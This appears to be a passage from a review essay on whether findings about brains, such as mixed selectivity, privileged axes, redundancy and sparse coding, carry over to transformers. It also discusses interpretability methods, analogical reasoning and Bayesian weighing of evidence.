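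The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi could connect the brain findings to artificial networks. If a monkey's prefrontal cortex and a language model were minimal solutions to the same hard task, the selectivity of the monkey's cells would carry over to the model's feedforward neurons. But the monkeys in these experiments perform small sets of laboratory tasks, while a language model predicts text. Bosch and colleagues also see little reason to expect close agreement between systems with such different inputs, goals and bodies. A fairer test would be to train artificial networks on the monkeys' tasks and compare the selectivity of their single units with that of the monkeys' cells.

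The two-memories argument has a similar problem, because a model with fixed weights is not at risk of overwriting what it has learned. Convergence would be a reason to expect separate fast and slow memory systems only in a model that faced that risk, such as one that kept updating its weights with each new conversation.

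## The case that brain findings do not carry over

Researchers who doubt that brain findings apply to transformers can accept most of the theory of convergence. They can agree that similar limits lead to similar solutions, and argue that transformers may reach different solutions because they share few of a brain's limits. Suppose brains have some property because firing a cell uses energy. A transformer does not have this limit, so brains would have the property whether or not transformers did. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so the finding is no evidence about transformers. A transformer may still have the property for a separate reason, but only research on transformers can establish that.

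Biological limits seem to shape what single cells respond to. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that these limits can even determine which algorithm a brain learns, in which case the responses of single cells reveal the algorithm. This defence of studying single neurons depends on the limits, so it doesn't extend to a system without them.

*Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* offers more direct evidence about MSTd, an area of the visual cortex that responds to the patterns of motion an animal sees as it moves. In artificial networks with a constraint against negative values, units tended to prefer a single direction of rotation, as MSTd cells do. In several networks without the constraint, some units preferred more than one direction. The constraint resembles a biological one, since a cell can't fire fewer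 than zero spikes. Serre and Pavlick apply the same reasoning to whole systems, arguing that a larger model need not come closer to a brain's mechanisms, because AI models improve with more data and computing power while brains gained their capacities through evolution and development.

### What a transformer lacks

Cortical cells are noisy, and the same picture can produce a different number of spikes each time an animal sees it. If the noise is independent from cell to cell, averaging over 100 cells cuts the error to a tenth, so a brain benefits from repeating a signal across many cells. A transformer computes the same activations every time it receives the same input, apart from rounding, and the randomness in a chatbot's answers comes from sampling the next token. Redundancy in the brain is therefore no reason to expect redundancy in a model, which has no comparable noise to average out.

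Spikes also use energy, and connections take up space. According to *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), the axes that brains use limit both the number of active neurons and the amount of wiring. A transformer normally performs the same multiplications whether or not an activation is zero, and its connections don't differ in length. So sparse activity and clusters of related cells in the cortex don't imply sparse activity or clusters of related units in a transformer. If a model's activity is sparse, the cause may be pressure to avoid interference.

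Signals in the cortex travel in loops, so a cell's response can change while the stimulus stays the same. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* tracks cells in 20-millisecond windows in a visual area that helps to recognize objects. It describes a switch in their code during the response to a picture, and compares them with units from AlexNet, which code an image in one fixed way. A transformer likewise computes each activation once per token position. Information moves up through the layers and can return to a lower one only after the model has produced a token and read it back in. Findings about activity that persists or changes within a cell therefore have no direct counterpart in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A transformer also doesn't need persistent activity to retain a word, because attention can read from the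 word's position again.

Brains and artificial networks also learn differently. In most accounts, a synapse changes according to local signals, such as the activity of the two cells it connects. Backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the final error. Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains do anything equivalent. Until they settle this, an explanation of how a cell came to respond as it does can't also explain a unit in a model. For example, a patient's concept cell may respond to two people because the patient often saw them together. A unit in a language model may instead respond to two features because that arrangement reduced the prediction error.

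Brains and language models also learn from very different input. *Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a brain learns continually over a lifetime, with periods when it is especially receptive to certain kinds of input, and that people learn language while acting in a physical and social world. Language models mostly learn from an enormous body of text. We therefore can't infer which things will have their own units in a language model from which things have their own cells in the brain. Face cells in the brain, for example, are no reason to expect face units in a text model. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found units for punctuation and for particular programming languages, which nobody would have predicted from the cortex.

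Finally, a transformer uses the same weights at every token position, as if a brain had an identical copy of each cell for every word on a page. A researcher who silences one feedforward neuron removes all the copies at once, which no brain lesion does. Reusing weights also eases the problem of the dog and the car, which together turned on all four units of the distributed code. A visual area has to represent both objects with the same cells at the same time. A transformer keeps separate vectors for the words "dog" and "car", so one reason for brains to use sparse codes applies less strongly to it. Some of the problem remains because attention later gathers information about several words into one vector.

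### What makes an axis privileged

These differences concern the causes of a property. There is also a difference in what counts as a unit. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains it with a network of two layers and no nonlinear function. If $O$ is any rotation, then

$$f(x)=W_2W_1x=(W_2O^{-1})(OW_1)x.$$

The first layer now produces rotated activity, and the second layer undoes the rotation. Every unit in between may respond to something new, but the output is exactly the same.

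The residual stream can be rotated in the same way. In a stream with two coordinates, the first could represent "plural" and the second "animal". Then "tables" would be (1, 0), "mouse" (0, 1) and "mice" (1, 1). Rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns these into roughly (0.7, 0.7), (−0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1.4). The first coordinate is now positive for "tables", negative for "mouse" and zero for "mice". A researcher who recorded only this coordinate might report mixed selectivity, even though the model would behave exactly as before if its matrices were rotated to match.

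A nonlinear function between the layers prevents this. Let $\rho$ turn negative values into zero, and take a layer whose two units receive the inputs $z=(1,-1)$. With $O$ again a rotation by 45 degrees,

$$\rho(z)=(1,0),\qquad O^{-1}\rho(Oz)=(1,-1).$$

The original layer deletes the second number because it is negative. The rotated layer receives roughly (1.4, 0), which has no negative number to delete, so it preserves both numbers. With this nonlinear function, only reordering the units or multiplying them by positive factors will always leave the layer's computation unchanged. This restriction gives feedforward neurons a privileged basis, which is why the mixed-selectivity argument can apply to them but not to the coordinates of the residual stream.

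There are more reasons to treat single neurons as meaningful units in a brain than single units in an artificial network. A neuron is a physical cell with its own threshold and one output, which many other cells receive, and it can't fire at a negative rate. Even so, the responses of single cells might be largely accidental. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) notes that rotating a population's activity changes every cell's response but preserves the similarities between the population's responses to different stimuli. It also shows that an optimal code can determine the responses of single cells, because, roughly, if those responses differ enough from one another, no rotation of the code is equally good.

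### Tests of whether single-unit axes are special

If the axes of a network are arbitrary, a second network trained separately should have different ones. Khosla and Williams (2023) tested this in *Soft Matching Distance*. They matched the units of one network with the most similar units of another, then gradually rotated the first network's activity and repeated the matching. Rotation preserves the distances between responses, so the matching score should stay level if only those distances matter. The score fell steadily in image classifiers, including pairs with different designs or training images. When Khosla and Williams rotated AlexNet's first-layer filters, the edge detectors largely disappeared.

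Khosla and colleagues extended the test to several kinds of brain data. They found that individuals' brains shared axes with one another and with artificial networks that handle the same kind of sensory input. In vision and hearing, the responses of single units or small patches of tissue therefore recur across systems. This is evidence for convergence and against the view that only whole populations matter.

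To find out why artificial networks have privileged axes, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025, *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*) trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The matching networks were more accurate whichever layer the researchers had targeted, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the gap to limits such as the nonlinear function, and suggest that a similar function in living cells gives brains their privileged axes. The experiment supports this explanation only in part, because the score they used also reflects the overall geometry. The matching networks may therefore have benefited from copying a good solution, whatever its axes.

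For language models the results are less clear. De Varda and colleagues ran the rotation test on the residual streams of 12 models, whose design gives no reason to expect special axes. Random rotation lowered the average correlation between matched units of different models only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but the correlation fell in every pair. Rotation also lowered correlations with activity in the brain's language areas, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The original axes matched linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, better than random ones did. But the best rotation the researchers could find did far better than the original axes, so they call the axes "partially canonical". They report that the original axes in visual and auditory cortex come much closer to the best possible ones.

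This result is compatible with the mathematics above. After training, one can rotate the stream without changing what the model computes, but the method that updates the weights during training may still favor some axes. De Varda and colleagues suspect that the cause is Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately and so does not treat all rotations alike. The advantage of the original axes was close to zero in models with random weights and grew during training. If Adam is the cause, the residual stream has acquired a mild version of a brain-like property from something brains don't have, as the skeptic's argument allows.

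*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) shows that small transformers can represent concepts in many different frames. In 12-layer models trained from different random starting points, the middle layers held concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, as expected of unrelated frames. When Oskin inserted a fixed rotation partway through the network before training, 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. A model could also be trained to use a randomly chosen frame.

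Some directions in a transformer's residual stream can matter even when its coordinate axes do not. The last step of a transformer scores each possible next token by measuring the stream along a direction for that token, and Oskin found that attention works at nearly right angles to these output directions. A 10-degree turn toward them, applied to the values that attention mixes, did 64 times as much damage to prediction as a random turn of the same size. Almost all the extra damage disappeared when attention no longer averaged across positions. Oskin concludes that the model's intermediate work stays away from the output directions because mixing words together would otherwise blur its predictions. A researcher who recorded from single coordinates could easily miss this arrangement.

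### Does the word "neuron" mislead?

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, attribute part of the confusion to vocabulary. Biological neurons are real objects that researchers can measure and manipulate. They argue that calling parts of an artificial network "neurons" led researchers to wrongly treat those parts as real objects too, and to expect each position in a vector to mean something. In their examples from the image classifier ResNet50, one unit responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. They explain such units by the freedom to change axes, which they acknowledge exists only where no nonlinear function intervenes.

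That exception covers their own examples, because the units in that layer of ResNet50 come after a nonlinear function. Free rotation therefore can't explain why those units respond to unrelated things. Superposition might explain it, since some features must share units when a network has more features than units. The argument from rotation is sound for the residual stream but does not apply to feedforward neurons.

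Solinsky and Pakhomov studied how language models make verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already examined the same ability in feedforward neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 feedforward neurons, sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between "has" and "have", kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced each remaining neuron's activation with its average. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because the researchers counted a neuron twice if it appeared at two token positions.

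Arora and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the feedforward blocks' outputs, which carry the same information as the neurons' activations but express it in the coordinates of the residual stream. With the same ranking method, circuits built from these outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. They say the likely reason is the neurons' privileged basis. Feedforward neurons behaved like real parts of the model in these tests, but the sentences were short and followed a few templates, so the result may not extend to more complicated behavior.

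An artificial neuron can be a distinct unit of a network without having a single meaning. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study of vision models in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. A neuron can recur across networks, or contribute much to a computation, without corresponding to anything people have a word for. Similarly, a prefrontal cell with mixed selectivity is a physical object, but its activity alone doesn't reveal which variable has changed.

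Solinsky and Pakhomov's second argument does apply to feedforward neurons. A single biological cell does far more than an artificial unit, and they cite an estimate that simulating one can take 1,000 artificial neurons. One-to-one comparisons are therefore doubtful. If a cell is more like a small network, a cell that combines two task variables may correspond to a whole circuit in a model rather than to one polysemantic neuron. But this objection concerns what a unit corresponds to in the brain, so it leaves open whether the unit is a natural part of the model.

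### Similar representations, different algorithms

Two systems could have perfectly matching representations and still compute them in different ways. Tosato and colleagues explain this with the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the method that achieves it, and the hardware that carries it out. They argue that similar representations show what a system has computed at each stage but not how it got from one stage to the next.

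Suppose two systems both represent the words of a sentence, then its subject, then the form of the verb. One finds the subject by working out the grammar, and the other picks the last noun that doesn't follow a preposition. For "The secretaries near the cars", both choose "secretaries", and their representations could agree at every stage. For "The athlete that the managers like", the second system wrongly picks "managers". If a brain-scanning experiment includes no sentences like this, the two systems could get the same score.

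Tosato and colleagues cite evidence that transformers that use only the preceding words, transformers that use the words on both sides, and older recurrent networks all produce activity that correlates with brain recordings. Researchers don't agree on which matches best. These designs process a sentence in very different ways, so we can't infer from these correlations which way the brain processes one.

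Networks may also represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complicated ones (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). A comparison of overall activity would then mostly reflect the simple features, even if the computation depended mainly on the complicated ones. It could make different algorithms look alike, or make a shared algorithm look different because the two systems represent features with different strengths. Tosato and colleagues recommend disturbing corresponding parts of both systems and comparing the effects. That would be better evidence, although two systems that use different methods can also fail in the same way on a limited set of tests.

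### Which differences matter for which property

Defenders of convergence reply that a difference between brains and artificial networks blocks an inference only if it affects the property in question. The geometric argument for broad, overlapping units, for example, holds whether or not the units are living cells. Some differences have also turned out to matter less than expected. Srivastava and colleagues note that artificial networks develop units for particular categories without any information that those categories are important, so cells selective for faces or food may not reflect how much these things matter to people. De Varda and colleagues found partially canonical axes both in transformers and in Mamba models, which do not use attention.

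By this test, the same difference can be decisive for one inference and irrelevant to another.

| Property inferred from brains | Differences that bear on it | Differences that probably do not |
|---|---|---|
| Many units repeat the same signal | Noise | Text instead of lived experience |
| Few units are active at once | Energy costs; a separate vector for each token | Local learning rules |
| Single units are special axes | Whether each unit has its own nonlinear function; the training algorithm | Whether the unit is a living cell |
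| The code changes during a response | Recurrent loops | Energy costs |
| New learning overwrites old | Whether weights change during use | Spikes |

Yamins and Nayebi's strongest reply is to the third row, since their theorems derive matching axes from the task and the nonlinear function without reference to energy or spikes. The theorems are informative only if a task needs most of the units in a layer. Yamins and Nayebi think this is plausible for language models because performance keeps improving as models grow, which suggests that the added units are useful. Continued improvement shows that some of the added units help, but not that most are necessary. Yamins and Nayebi agree that researchers would have to measure this by removing units or training narrower networks. They also cite a comparison of earlier language models whose overall representations were similar even where individual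 neurons differed.

Researchers often don't know why brains have a given property, although the table is written as if they do. Without knowing the cause, neither side can tell whether a particular difference between brains and artificial networks matters. One way to test a suspected cause is to add it to an artificial network and see whether the property appears, as the MSTd study did with its constraint against negative values. If the property appears only with the constraint, a finding about brains gives little reason to expect it in a transformer that lacks the constraint. If the property also appears without the constraint, the constraint's absence from transformers is a weaker objection to carrying the finding over.

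## The case for borrowing questions and methods but not conclusions

Researchers can add a suspected cause of a brain-like property to an artificial network and see whether the property appears. People who disagree about how closely transformers resemble brains can still agree on what the result would show, because the experiment is on the network itself. Some researchers take hypotheses, tools and warnings from neuroscience but hold, as a general rule, that only experiments on a network can settle a claim about that network. Hu and colleagues, who propose five principles for such inferences, lean toward this view when they recommend testing in each network whether neurons or patterns are the right unit.

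### What the older field has to offer

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, respond to critics who say that interpretability methods create a false sense of understanding, that their results generalize poorly, and that nobody has made clear what would count as understanding a model. Cognitive neuroscientists have dealt with similar criticisms for longer, so Vilas and colleagues recommend adopting that field's ways of building and testing explanations. This recommendation does not extend to the field's findings about brains.

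Finding where a process happens doesn't explain how it works. Neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits take part in speech processing, but they understood the parts better only after proposing the steps of the computation. In language models, researchers traced factual knowledge to the middle feedforward layers, but later work showed that changing those layers does not reliably edit the facts as expected.

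A second warning is that a complete map of a system may not explain what the system does. Some neuroscientists hoped that mapping all of the brain's connections would lead to explanations of thought, but one critic said such projects "overpromised and underdelivered". *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) adds that a full map of a tiny worm's neurons and connections was not enough to explain its behavior. Researchers who study a transformer have the full map from the start. Yet *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that people still fail to predict many of the abilities that emerge, even though they understand the hardware and the arithmetic well.

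Both papers propose working at several of Marr's levels at once. Vilas and colleagues illustrate this with factual recall, where the goal is to return an attribute when given a subject and a relation, such as "Paris" for "France" and "capital". One possible method is to raise the scores of everything associated with France and everything associated with capitals, add the two sets of scores and pick the highest total. "France" might raise the scores of Paris, wine and the euro, and "capital" those of Paris, London and Tokyo, so Paris wins. The next step is to look for parts of the model that could do this. A feedforward block could, if some of its neurons detect the subject and write related attributes to the stream. In that case, the weights should contain particular patterns that are missing from an untrained model.

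Vilas and colleagues also want researchers to put such predictions through severe tests, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Researchers should therefore ask how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent, and try the method on systems whose design they already know.

He and colleagues apply the levels to deception. Before looking for the components responsible, a researcher would have to define lying for an AI system and ask how the model represents both the truth and the intention to deceive. They find that most interpretability research has concentrated on components and neglected to define the behavior. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, take a related lesson from psychology, which moved in the 1960s from studying only behavior to studying mental representations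 and processes. They distinguish what a model represents from what operations it performs on those representations.

Borrowing questions and methods assumes very little about brains and transformers. He et al. introduce Marr's levels with the example of a cash register, which adds numbers by some method on some hardware. Because the levels apply even to a cash register, they can organize research on a language model, but their fit is no evidence that the model works like a brain.

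Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows the more specific question of when parts of two systems count as the same part. No two nervous systems are identical, so neurophysiologists compare cells by the genes they express, what they seem to do, when they are active and what they connect to. Trott proposes five ways components of two language models could correspond. They could have the same function, sit at a similar position, develop at a similar point in training, interact with other components in similar ways, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

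Trott then measured two of these, position and development, for attention heads that attend to the previous token. A head's score on a sentence is the average fraction of attention it gives to the preceding token, starting from the second token, so a head that attends only to the preceding token scores 1. The study used four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with nine training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. In all four sizes, heads with high scores emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. They emerged earlier and reached higher scores in the larger models. Their positions varied much more than their development did, even among runs of the same size. The study covers one very simple kind of head, and Trott notes that an attention pattern alone doesn't establish a head's function. Still, if location in one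 training run poorly predicts location in another run of the same model, the location of a function in a brain is a poor guide to its location in a transformer.

### Does interpretability already have a paradigm?

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the concepts, methods and standards that researchers in a mature science share. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers don't yet share these. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Sharkey argues that the field has always had a paradigm, because it inherited nearly everything from computational neuroscience and connectionism.

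The inherited ideas include the claims that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be added together in the same neurons. The methods look similar too. Researchers who collect the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron are doing roughly what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in 1959 to show what particular cells in the visual system respond to. Ablating part of an artificial network resembles burning or cooling brain tissue. The standards for a good result are also alike, since a "Donald Trump neuron" in CLIP counts as a discovery for much the same reason as a Jennifer Aniston neuron in a patient's brain.

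Sharkey's most persuasive example is an idea that interpretability researchers failed to take from neuroscience. Until about 2021, many of them concentrated on single neurons, and polysemantic neurons became a crisis for their program. By then, neuroscientists had been reporting mixed selectivity for perhaps two decades. The two phenomena may not be the same, but anyone who knew the older literature would have had a reason to doubt that each neuron has one meaning.

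The parallels in method are less persuasive. Turning something up or down and measuring the effect is the most basic kind of experiment. Geneticists disable genes and engineers disconnect parts, and people would surely have tried silencing artificial neurons even if computational neuroscience had never existed. The ideas are hard to credit to neuroscience alone, because most date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers often worked together. More specialized methods, such as reducing activity to a few dimensions and looking for cycles in it, are better evidence of borrowing from neuroscience. Sharkey grants that the classification is subjective, and that interpretability could well be pre-paradigmatic if it is seen as a branch of machine learning.

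An inherited paradigm may also be bad. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* notes that lesion experiments fail to reveal how a microprocessor works. It also includes a joke in which researchers find a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and conclude that it must be polysemantic. The quantity is presumably entropy, which has a single meaning in thermodynamics, but the researchers lack that concept. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may likewise respond to one thing that nobody has yet thought to look for.

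The debate about paradigms has little bearing on whether a particular brain finding holds in a transformer, because two fields can use the same methods to study very different things. But fields that share methods may also make the same mistakes, so interpretability researchers have good reason to read about the failures of neuroscience as well as its discoveries.

### Sparse coding, from the visual cortex to language models

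Sparse coding shows how researchers can adopt a tool from neuroscience and then judge it by its results in networks. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why cells in V1 respond to edges. They looked for a set of image elements $\phi_i$ that could rebuild any small patch $x$ of a natural image from only a few elements at a time. Roughly, they minimized

$$\Big\|x-\sum_i a_i\phi_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i),$$

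where $a_i$ is the amount of element $i$ in the patch and $S$ penalizes amounts other than zero. The procedure used no recordings from cells, yet the elements it found were small edges at particular angles, much like the patterns that V1 cells prefer.

A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to a language model. In place of an image patch it takes an activation vector $h$ from somewhere in the model and computes

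$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $z$ usually has many more entries than $h$. Training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping nearly all of $z$ at zero, either through a penalty or by zeroing all but the $k$ largest entries (TopK). Each entry of $z$ has its own direction in activation space, given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Researchers hope these directions are the features the model uses, even where its neurons are polysemantic.

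Olshausen and Field could compare their elements with recordings from real cells. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers need indirect checks, such as training a second autoencoder that differs only in its random starting weights. If there is a single correct set of features and the method finds it, both autoencoders should learn the same set.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this check in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other and counted the pair as shared if the two features' reading directions and writing directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0.) Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on one layer of a small Pythia model, shared 42 percent of their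 features. On a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30 percent. Across nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning does not guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

The result depends on the method. Overlap fell as autoencoders grew and rose with longer training, and TopK autoencoders agreed less than those trained with an older kind of penalty. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which 94 percent of the features in a small autoencoder had a close match in a second run. But Leask and colleagues also found that features may not be basic units. They trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions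 of a larger autoencoder, and it accounted for 55 percent of the variation among those directions by combining about four simpler directions for each.

A large experiment on GPT-2 suggests that unstable features tend to mark superficial things, such as fragments of words. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each and recorded how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. The average was about 75 percent, but they compared only the writing directions, so this figure can't be compared directly with those of Paulo and Belrose. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The researchers also removed features to see how the model's predictions changed. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often,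 yet removing the stable ones did far more damage.

The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same tabletop with different pairs of axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and southeast. Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability is of this kind. If so, researchers should be more confident about the region than about any single direction within it.

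Other checks are more worrying. Shi and colleagues report that when Korznikov and colleagues froze an autoencoder's directions at random values, it scored 0.87 on a common automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. Frozen directions did much worse in some tests of control over a model's behavior, so training improves something that the interpretability score doesn't measure. Makelov and colleagues used an artificial dataset with exactly two clusters and found that an autoencoder with 1,000 features met the training objective better than the best one with two. The objective can therefore reward splitting a feature that has no parts.

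These researchers could find out how well the method worked without evidence from the visual cortex. Sparse coding's success in explaining V1 gave people a reason to try it on language models, but that success couldn't show that the features would be unique. Its failures on language models don't count against its explanation of V1. They also don't refute superposition, as Shi and colleagues point out, because a model could use overlapping directions that autoencoders recover badly.

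The successor method that Sharkey prefers departs further from neuroscience. It splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into parts that each do one job. Neuroscientists rarely study the strengths of synapses this way, and Sharkey suspects that this is because the strengths are so hard to measure. As of 2025, the method had not yet been shown to work well on large models.

### When a resemblance supports a conclusion

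Drawing a conclusion about a transformer from a finding about the cortex requires an argument that the two systems are alike, whereas borrowing a tool does not. The reasoning is that the source (the cortex) and the target (the transformer) are similar in some known respects, and the source has a further property, so the target probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews attempts to say when this form of argument is good.

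Counting the similarities between two things doesn't show whether an analogy between them is sound. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same color as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as" among line segments. Swans of one color often gather in groups, but this gives no reason to expect equal line segments to do so. More similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which resemble present-day Mars more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life harder, so the closer resemblance is no reason to think life is more likely on Mars now than it was then.

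Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 that whether an analogy is good depends on the relations *within* each system. In the source (the system one reasons from), the shared properties must be causally connected to the property one wants to infer. There must also be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection holds in the target (the system one reasons about). Hesse also rejected analogies that fail at an essential point. For example, physicists had treated heat flow like fluid flow, but heat turned out not to be conserved as a fluid is.

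The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the causal requirement too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that lightning would also share electricity's attraction to pointed metal. His argument, which ended with "Let the experiment be made," was reasonable even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this attraction.

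In 2010, Paul Bartha replaced Hesse's requirement with two tests. First, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the inferred property in the source, whether by a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it. The prediction that image classifiers have edge detectors passes both tests, because efficient coding of natural images explains the brain's edge detectors and the classifiers also learn from natural images. The inference from redundant signals in the cortex to redundant signals in a transformer passes the first test, because averaging over cells reduces noise, but fails the second, because a transformer has no comparable noise. The mixed-selectivity argument has trouble with the first test, because it lacks a stated connection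 between learning many tasks and mixing variables within single cells.

An analogy that passes may make a hypothesis more probable, or it may only show that the hypothesis deserves investigation. Pietsch makes a related distinction between predictive and conceptual analogies in *A causal approach to analogy*. People who hold the middle position readily accept that a brain finding can make a hypothesis worth investigating, but are wary of treating the finding as evidence that the hypothesis is true.

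Even borrowing only questions and methods has a drawback, because an analogy influences which experiments people think of doing. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks, so they searched the light from atoms for the frequency patterns of a vibrating object. Quantum theory later explained that light differently. Interpretability researchers who borrow all their questions from neuroscience might similarly overlook mechanisms that exist only in transformers. Testing every borrowed hypothesis on networks wouldn't correct this, because none of those hypotheses would be about the overlooked mechanisms.

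### The extrapolator's circle

Bartha's second test requires some knowledge of the target, which creates a problem that Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised in the 1990s about animal experiments. If a drug works in mice, a researcher can be confident that it will work in people only after learning that the relevant mechanism is the same in both. That requires studying the mechanism in people, which makes the mice unnecessary. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle.

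Daniel Steel proposed a solution in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). A researcher can work out the mechanism step by step in the source and then compare the two systems only at the steps where they are likely to differ in a way that affects the outcome. Checking a late step can make earlier checks unnecessary, because an earlier difference can affect the outcome only through the later step. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a mold poison that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. In rats, mice and people, the liver turns aflatoxin into a reactive substance that can damage DNA. Mice neutralize this substance very efficiently, whereas rats and people do not. Rats are therefore the better guide to the danger for people, and a researcher can learn this from a few chemical comparisons, without running an experiment that could give people cancer.

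This solution is seldom available for inferences from brains to transformers, because it requires knowing the mechanism in the source, and nobody knows the mechanism in enough detail for most of the brain findings that interpretability researchers cite. It is also less necessary than in medicine, where doctors rely on animals because experiments on people are dangerous and often unethical. A transformer is usually far easier to study than a brain. Trott, for example, ran the whole study of attention heads on a laptop.

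Extrapolation from one model to another is harder to avoid. A company may want to know how a model will behave before training it, and outsiders often can't inspect the weights of the most capable models. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a discussion of Steel's book, describes many difficulties in research on language models as questions about the limits of extrapolation. Steel's method has better prospects here because two transformers have the same basic design and a researcher can examine the smaller one completely. The results on attention heads suggest that the comparison should concentrate on which layer a given kind of head is in, since this needs to be checked again in the larger model. The claim that such heads exist may carry over with little checking.

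### What a brain finding is worth in odds

Bayes' rule shows the difference between these kinds of evidence. Suppose a researcher gives a claim about a transformer even odds. A brain finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises the odds to 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of 1.2/2.2, or about 55 percent. The table compares this with stronger evidence and adds a researcher who starts at 20 percent. All the likelihood ratios are invented for illustration.

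| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain finding alone | 1.2 | 55% | 23% |
| Same finding, with a shared cause established | 6 | 86% | 60% |
| Direct experiment on the network | 20 | 95% | 83% |

Neuroscience accounts for only part of the rise to 86 percent in the second row. Showing that the brain and the network share the cause requires showing that the cause operates in the network, and that evidence comes from studying the network.

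How much the brain finding adds also depends on whether the direct experiment has been done. If the lines of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply. For a researcher whose experiment has already brought the claim to 95 percent, a brain finding with a ratio of 1.2 raises it only to 96 percent. If the experiment instead counts against the claim, with a ratio of 1 to 20, even the well-supported analogy leaves the claim at 23 percent. Before the experiment, though, a small increase can be useful. Someone who can test only one of several equally important hypotheses has a reason to start with the one at 55 percent.

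These figures support the middle position only when the experiment reliably separates true claims from false ones. Suppose a test succeeds 80 percent of the time when a claim is true and 4 percent when it is false, a likelihood ratio of 20. If false claims pass 40 percent of the time instead, the ratio falls to 2, and success raises a probability of 50 percent only to 67 percent, far less than the well-supported analogy does. The automated interpretability score that random directions nearly matched is a real example of a weak test. It comes from an experiment on a network, but a high score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

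## Is mixed selectivity in cortex the same thing as polysemantic neurons in language models?

The mixed-selectivity argument draws a conclusion about a language model's neurons from the responses of cells in the prefrontal cortex. This inference would be much safer if mixed selectivity and polysemanticity were the same phenomenon, and some interpretability researchers have treated them that way. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), for example, says that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity".

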